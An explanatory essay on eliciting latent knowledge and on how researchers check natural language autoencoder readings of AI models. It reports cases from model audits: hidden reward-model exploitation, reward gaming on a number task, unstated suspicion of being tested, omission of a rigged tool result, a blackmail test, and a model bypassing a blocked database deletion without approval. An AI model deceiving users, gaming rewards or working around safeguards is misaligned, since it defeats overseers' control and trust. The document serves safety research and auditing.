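In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says the difficulty is that if our systems know things we don't, we can't be sure of recovering that information.

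LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. A planner chooses the actions whose predicted pictures look best. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was happening. The model might represent the tampering, because it affects the pictures, but nothing in the pictures would reveal it.

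Rewarding a model for correct answers about the cameras would not ensure that it reports what it represents. Developers can mark an answer correctly only when they can find out the truth themselves, and in those cases a model that reports what it represents gets the same marks as one that reports what a well-informed person would conclude. Their answers differ only when people are mistaken, and developers would then mark the honest answer wrong.

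Denamganaï argues in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that any experiment that tests a translation tool by labeling its descriptions of an activation as true or false either solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) or assumes it away. He distinguishes claims about the input conversation, claims whose truth depends only on the activation, and claims about the model's whole process, such as what it plans. Without access to the model's latent knowledge, people can check only the claims about the conversation, so he tested only those.

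A good translation has to be specific as well as true. Even with an answer key to check for truth, many descriptions can be true of the same activation, including "the model is processing text". Denamganaï therefore measures how informative a description is by the negative logarithm of the share of activations it is true of. With natural logarithms, a description true of every activation scores 0, and one true of a single activation in 1,000 scores about 6.9.

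In ELK's camera example, the developers assume that the model represents the tampering but worry that they cannot check its report. Quine's worry is that some questions may have no right report. Christiano's aim avoids much of that difficulty. In a talk abstract in Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, he argues that recovering a model's knowledge would go much of the way towards safe deployment even if it worked only in straightforward cases, by which he means cases with little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe it.

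### Does access to the mechanism settle the question?

Quine's linguist and Davidson's interpreter could observe only behaviour. In 1974, David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knew all the facts about a man named Karl as a physical system and had to work out from them what Karl believed, desired and meant. Nobody could gather all those facts about a person, but Chalmers notes that researchers can know nearly all the computational facts about an AI system and find out what it would do under other conditions.

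This rules out many rival translations. A probe on the Othello network could have detected a pattern that merely accompanied black tiles, but changing the pattern made that much less likely. Interventions can also test the links between representations, which is where critics of Quine's bolder claim expect rival manuals to fail. Quine accepted that physical facts settle most claims about belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the relevant facts were states of the nervous system that explain what a person does or would do. He made exceptions for cases such as a professed belief in the essential nobility of man, where there may be nothing in the person's nervous system that distinguishes belief from lip service.

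The opposing view is that inspecting the mechanism still leaves the translation indeterminate. Quine considered the objection that a bilingual speaker's brain must contain the correct translation. He was willing to grant that her brain contains a way of pairing sentences, but argued that another bilingual could pair them differently while speaking both languages exactly as she does. A brain scan might show which pairing each used, but that would not make either pairing correct.

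Inferring an AI system's beliefs from computational facts requires a theory of content, and these theories disagree. Chalmers acknowledges that theories based on use often leave several interpretations open. His example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is sycophantic. The feature might represent the concept of sycophancy, but a model can flatter people without having that concept.

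Most popular theories also make content depend on the surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's example, a person on Earth and a person on a planet whose rivers contain a different but similar liquid have the same internal states, but their word "water" refers to different substances. Chalmers thinks interpreters can usually work around this by including facts about the environment or by using a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

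The first position is more convincing for claims about things like the location of an Othello tile, where researchers can compare the activations with the world and then alter the activations. It is less convincing for claims about suspicion or intent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently after researchers removed the directions for "fake" and "fictional", which fits both "the model believes this is a test" and "the model is treating these emails as fiction".

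If two translations of a state predict different behaviour in some situation, researchers can test which is better by creating that situation. If no possible experiment could separate them, the choice matters as little to an operator as whether a word is translated as "rabbit" or "attached rabbit parts". The choice is difficult when two translations agree in every situation researchers have tried but would differ in an untested one, such as a real deployment. Until someone tests that situation, an operator who prefers one translation is relying on something other than the evidence, which may be how naturally the translation would describe a person.

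## How can an operator check a reading before acting on it?

An operator can check a reading by working out what else would be true if it were correct, then looking for that evidence without the translation tool. She might search the training data for a cause, compare the reading with another method, edit the model's activations, or try the tool on a model whose secret she already knows. Anthropic's researchers have used all four methods to check readings from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), and several readings held up. Readings about whether a model privately suspects it is being tested are harder to check, and small error rates can badly distort them.

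### Searching for the cause

The check worked best on the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. One prompt that drew a Russian reply mentioned vodka, which might have explained the switch. But the NLA's descriptions of activations at tokens before "vodka" already referred to Russian, and an activation cannot contain information from later tokens. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

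They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not just naming foreign languages at random.

Nothing in the prompts justified such a persistent guess about the user, so the researchers suspected the training data. They later found the examples with translated prompts and untranslated responses there.

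Finding these examples does not prove that they caused the switches. Proving that would require retraining the model without them. Nor does it confirm that the model represented the user as Russian, since the model could have learned to reply in Russian to certain kinds of prompt without representing anything about the user. An engineer who only wants to remove the fault does not need to know which of these happened.

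This check requires access to the training data, which a company that rents a model does not have. It also works only if the source of the behaviour can be found. Anthropic points out that the data behind a misaligned motive might be extremely rare, or that no specific data might be responsible.

### Comparing the reading with another method

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt stated that the user could not see tool outputs, but it also included an instruction to report results accurately. The model answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned 492.

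The NLA's description of the activation at that answer referred to deception. If the model had planned to hide the tool's result, the plan should have appeared before the answer, but descriptions of the preceding tokens did not mention deception. They suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later returned to that number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch as it wrote the answer, not planned to deceive. An operator who read only the description at the answer might conclude that the model had planned to hide the tool's result.

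They checked this account with an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Lindsey and colleagues used the same kind of graph to trace the Texas step. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its answer, it drew more strongly on its own result than on the tool's.

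The graph supports the NLA's account of where 491 came from. It is weaker evidence about deception, because a model can rely on its own arithmetic and still mislead a user by leaving out the tool's result. The lack of references to deception doesn't rule it out either, since an NLA description has room for only a few topics. Checking whether the model also ignores the tool when the tool is right is more useful to an operator than searching for dishonest plans.

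Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they are unlikely to make the same mistake. An attribution graph's feature labels can be wrong, but the graph does not use the NLA's verbalizer, so the verbalizer's guesses don't affect it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, warns that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The NLA work has some of this problem, because Claude wrote the summaries used to start the NLA's training, the NLA consists of modified copies of Claude, and Claude graded the reports from the audit described below.

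A second method can also miss something that is there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes a search for reasoning about graders that the model did not write down during coding tasks. The researchers ran an NLA on 50 tokens from each transcript. They checked its results with probes built from pairs of sentences, such as "The Assistant is writing code:" and a version adding that someone will grade the code. The difference between a pair's activations gives a direction, and transcripts the NLA flagged lay further along these directions than other transcripts from the same tasks.

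Sparse autoencoders did not detect the grader reasoning. Anthropic could not tell whether the autoencoders lacked the right features or the researchers had misinterpreted them. An operator who had used only a sparse autoencoder might have concluded that no such reasoning had occurred.

### Editing the description and watching the behaviour

If a description captures something that the model uses, changing that part of the state should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. NLAs offer a convenient way to try this, because the reconstructor turns text into activations. A researcher can edit a description, rebuild an activation from each version, and add the difference to the original activation h:

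Δ = rebuilt activation (edited text) − rebuilt activation (original text)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the edit. If h has a length of 10 and α is 0.5, the researcher adds a vector of length 5.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot, where the NLA had suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to end on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, then added the resulting vector at the end of the first line. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

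The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement reliably produced "mouse" with an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The Opus NLA may therefore have been reading a layer where the plan had less influence.

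The result of the couplet test also has a simpler explanation. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning a rhyme.

The next experiment avoided this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had noticed that even numbers earned the reward, suspected an alignment test, and was still considering both odd and even answers.

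This time, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description. They averaged the vectors from five descriptions of the same token and added the result at that token, near the end of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did without the edit or with a random vector added. All its answers were numbers. Since the edit did not mention any particular answer, the result is better evidence that the description had captured something the model used to choose its answer.

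Small changes to the prompt, the size of the reward or the numerical details of running the model could alter whether the model preferred even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public service. The edit is therefore evidence only about one narrow set-up, not about how the model generally responds to rewards.

An edit tests only the edited claim. A successful change from rabbit to mouse does not make the description's invented line about a white jacket any more credible. Makelov and colleagues also showed that an edit can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

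Researchers also need to measure the effects of arbitrary edits, because without that comparison any small change in behaviour might look like confirmation. When Anthropic suppressed directions connected with testing in Claude Mythos 5, it compared the effects with those of suppressing five arbitrary directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. Suppressing a direction for behaving differently under observation clearly reduced the model's written mentions of testing and increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing one for being in a test rather than a conversation had no more effect than the arbitrary edits.

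### Trying the tool on a model with a known secret

Researchers can also test a tool by training a secret into a model and seeing whether the tool helps someone discover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to tailor its answers to reward models, the systems that score answers during training.

The model's training text included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from a harmless liking for chocolate in recipes to an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide why.

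The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the earlier paper describing this model. The agent could talk to the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To win, the agent had to go beyond noticing the chocolate and discover that the model was knowingly exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

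| What the auditor had | How it did |
|---|---|
| An NLA, but no training data | Won 12% to 15% of the time |
| Other interpretability tools, but no NLA or training data | Won less than 3% of the time |
| All the training data | An NLA raised the win rate, but a sparse autoencoder did not |
| Only the early training text, which contained the invented study | Searching worked well, and an NLA gave no further benefit |

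Anthropic published the percentages in the first two rows. In a typical successful audit, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that connected the chocolate to known biases in reward models. The NLA's own training text did not include the invented study, but the NLA began as a copy of the secretive model and may have inherited information about the study from it. The researchers think NLA training helped bring that information out.

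The auditor did better with only the early training text than with all the data. When it had all the data, it tended to assume that the problem came from later training and to search there, which led it away from the invented study. An auditor can therefore miss a cause in the data it has because it expects to find the cause elsewhere.

A language model graded the audit reports. The researchers had extended its rubric to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, because the older rubric undervalued that evidence. They checked the grader against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand. Extending the rubric was reasonable, but it probably helped NLAs more than it helped data searches.

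The NLA helped the auditor, but an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive of this kind. If an audit would find the motive 13% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers her estimate only to 0.435/(0.435 + 0.5), or about 47%. Ten independent audits that find nothing would lower it to about 20%. Repeated audits with the same NLA are not independent, though, because the tool may miss the same thing every time.

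*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)* reports a simpler test of this kind, run by outside researchers on twelve open models trained to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without stating it. NLAs made for the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions read, without being retrained for the altered models. This suggests that a developer may not need a new NLA after every round of fine-tuning. But the model's hints may have given the word away, as in Karvonen and colleagues' test with secret words.

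### Suspicions that a model doesn't write down

In one run of a blackmail test like the one given to Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail anyone, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Because nobody can look up what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make a model more or less suspicious and checked whether the NLA's results changed to match. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A separate model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and one such description was enough to flag the transcript. When two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, they agreed with the separate model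 97% of the time.

Anthropic first compared tests with ordinary use. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. The NLA flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website, which came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

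It also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic staff using Claude to write code. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may have reflected the topic rather than a suspicion. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate background rate and used 5% as their cutoff. But with only 50 transcripts, the true background rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 26% stands out much more clearly than one just above 5%.

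Next, they took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that mentioned testing and on a matching prompt that did not, and used it to steer the model towards or away from representing a test. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards this representation raised the number of flags, and steering away lowered it.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. In all eleven cases, the NLA flagged the realistic versions no more often than the originals, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

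All three results could mean that the model sometimes suspects a test without saying so, or that the translator is guessing from the subject matter. An exam question looks like a test to any reader, and rewriting it as a chemist's message removes that clue for both the translator and the model. Steering rules out some guessing from the text but, as in the pirate experiment, detecting an added vector doesn't show that a tool can detect a suspicion the model formed by itself. A useful further check would be to give the text around each token to a model with no access to the activations and count how often that model also mentions a test.

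In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the suspicious remark was only a small part of each. If 1% of a response's tokens expressed suspicion, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss all of them about 60% of the time. But sampling does not fully explain the result, because the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention it either. The NLA can therefore miss a suspicion that the model has written in plain English, so a low rate of flags is not good evidence that a model was unsuspicious.

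### How false alarms accumulate

Because one description is enough to flag a transcript, even a rare grading error can have a large effect. Suppose that each description has a probability p of producing a false flag, and that the errors are independent. With n descriptions, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| False flags per description | Transcripts wrongly flagged with 50 descriptions | With 300 descriptions |
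|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% |

A tool could be right about 99% of individual descriptions and still flag 39% of transcripts from a model that never suspected anything. The grader agreed with the researchers 97% of the time, which is too low to rule this out. If every disagreement were a false alarm, and false alarms were equally common in ordinary transcripts, the NLA would wrongly flag about 78% of those transcripts.

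The grader's error rate must be far lower on real conversations, because it flagged less than 1% of them with 50 descriptions each, which allows at most about one false flag per 5,000 descriptions. However, an operator cannot assume the same rate on test material. The researchers had difficulty getting the grader to separate descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format or subject, and that confusion is much more likely with benchmark problems than with everyday conversations. If the grader falsely flagged just 0.6% of the descriptions for such problems, that alone would account for the 26% rate on SWE-bench Verified.

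In practice, errors would probably cluster, because descriptions of the same transcript are similar. For a given error rate, clustering lowers the share of transcripts flagged, since several false flags then fall on the same transcript. Researchers could measure the problem directly by counting the flags on tasks that look like benchmarks but come from real users.

Anthropic has since changed both parts of the method. For grader reasoning in Mythos 5, it added a second pass, in which Claude reviewed the flagged descriptions alongside the nearby text and a summary of the task before deciding whether to count the transcript. For suspicion of a test, Anthropic sampled 300 tokens and reported the percentage whose descriptions mentioned a test, rather than whether any did. With this measure, an error rate of 0.1% adds 0.1 percentage points to the average score, however many tokens the researchers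 sample.

### Why the rates are only good for comparisons

A 26% rate means that the researchers flagged 26% of transcripts, after sampling 50 tokens from each and flagging it if any token's description mentioned a test. It does not mean that the model was 26% sure it was in a test, or that it suspected one on 26% of the problems. The rate also depends on how many tokens are sampled. If 1% of a transcript's descriptions mentioned a test, the chance of flagging it would be 39% with 50 tokens and 63% with 100, although the model had not changed.

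Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe this choice as arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. If an original test gets a rate of 20% and a realistic version gets 8%, the developer has some reason to prefer the realistic version, but she can't conclude that the model took it to be real 92% of the time. Even the comparison is fair only if the two sets of transcripts have similar error rates, which may not be true when the responses are of very different kinds.

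Other measures of suspicion may not provide an absolute scale either. Anthropic compared three on Mythos 5: the NLA, a set of probes, and the model's answer to a follow-up question about how likely it was that the transcript came from a test. All three scored tests higher than real coding sessions, and scored scenarios higher when another Claude model had rated them as more suspicious. But their scores for individual transcripts were only weakly correlated.

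The results differed most for tests that Anthropic had built from real coding sessions. The probes gave these tests about the same suspicion scores as real sessions, but the NLA and the follow-up question gave them markedly higher scores. A developer using only the probes would have concluded that the tests were now realistic enough.

Anthropic suggests that suspicion of a test may take several forms that the methods capture differently, or that some of the methods may be noisy or biased. Each method has a known weakness. The follow-up question makes the model consider whether it was being tested, so it may form a suspicion it did not have while working. One probe uses the direction that separates testing from conversation, which may partly represent friendliness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 with a vector built in much the same way, so some of the effect they saw might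 have come from a change of tone.

### Matching the checks to the decision

These checks are becoming routine at Anthropic. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)* describes NLAs as common in audits before a model's release, and proposes tests modelled on auditing work to measure how much NLAs help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that an AI investigator used an NLA on transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as concerning, after which Claude grouped the findings and people reviewed them. Most of the activations came from an early version of the model, so a developer would have to reproduce any important finding on the released version.

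An operator can sometimes act without settling what the model believed, as one finding from that process shows. Opus 5 tried to delete rows from a live database table, and a policy blocked it. Its notes listed two options, asking the user to run the command or working around the block, and it then used the workaround without asking. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it represented the user as having already approved. The transcript shows that the user had approved nothing, so an operator should stop the deletion and close the workaround whether or not those descriptions were accurate.

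Another finding has no such support in the transcript. While Opus 5 wrote notes for its own later sessions, which the task allowed, NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned "self-preservation". Anthropic noticed that these read like labels for a type of document, not like a wish to survive, and did not consider them concerning in themselves. Restricting the model on this evidence would be premature. An operator could instead test whether the model writes different notes when she tells it that another model will take over the work.

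How thoroughly to check a reading therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Pausing a run usually does little harm and is easy to undo, so an operator can pause on an unconfirmed reading and check it afterwards. An engineer looking for a bug needs only a lead to follow up. A decision to release a model, or to dismiss the result of a safety test, should rest on several checks that could have shown the reading to be wrong. The table lists the checks in the order an operator would normally try them.

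| Check | What it can rule out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the reading with the transcript and with readings of nearby tokens | Invented quotations and claims that appear only once | A few minutes and some extra descriptions |
| Change the prompt and read again | An explanation based on a single word, such as "vodka" | A few new runs |
| Use the same tool on ordinary transcripts | A signal that appears wherever one looks | About 25,000 tokens per transcript for 50 NLA descriptions |
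| Use a different method | Mistakes peculiar to the translator | A set of probes, or hours of work on an attribution graph |
| Edit the activation, with meaningless edits for comparison | A representation that has no effect on the behaviour | Many runs and full access to the model |
| Search the training data | A proposed cause that is not there | Access to the data and a specific idea of what to look for |
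| Plant a secret in another model | A tool that cannot find secrets of that kind | Training a special model, and perhaps a new NLA |

Planting a secret comes last because it tests the tool rather than the specific reading, but a developer can do it once, before any urgent decision arises. A customer who can use a commercial model only through its public service is usually limited to comparing the model's output with its actions and changing the prompt. She depends on the developer for any other check.

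If the checks still disagree, as the three measures did for Mythos 5, the developer can look for a step that makes sense whether or not the NLA reading is correct. For example, if the reading suggests that a test looks artificial to the model, the developer can rebuild the test from real work. This takes some time, but it makes the result more informative if the reading is correct and still improves the test if it is wrong.
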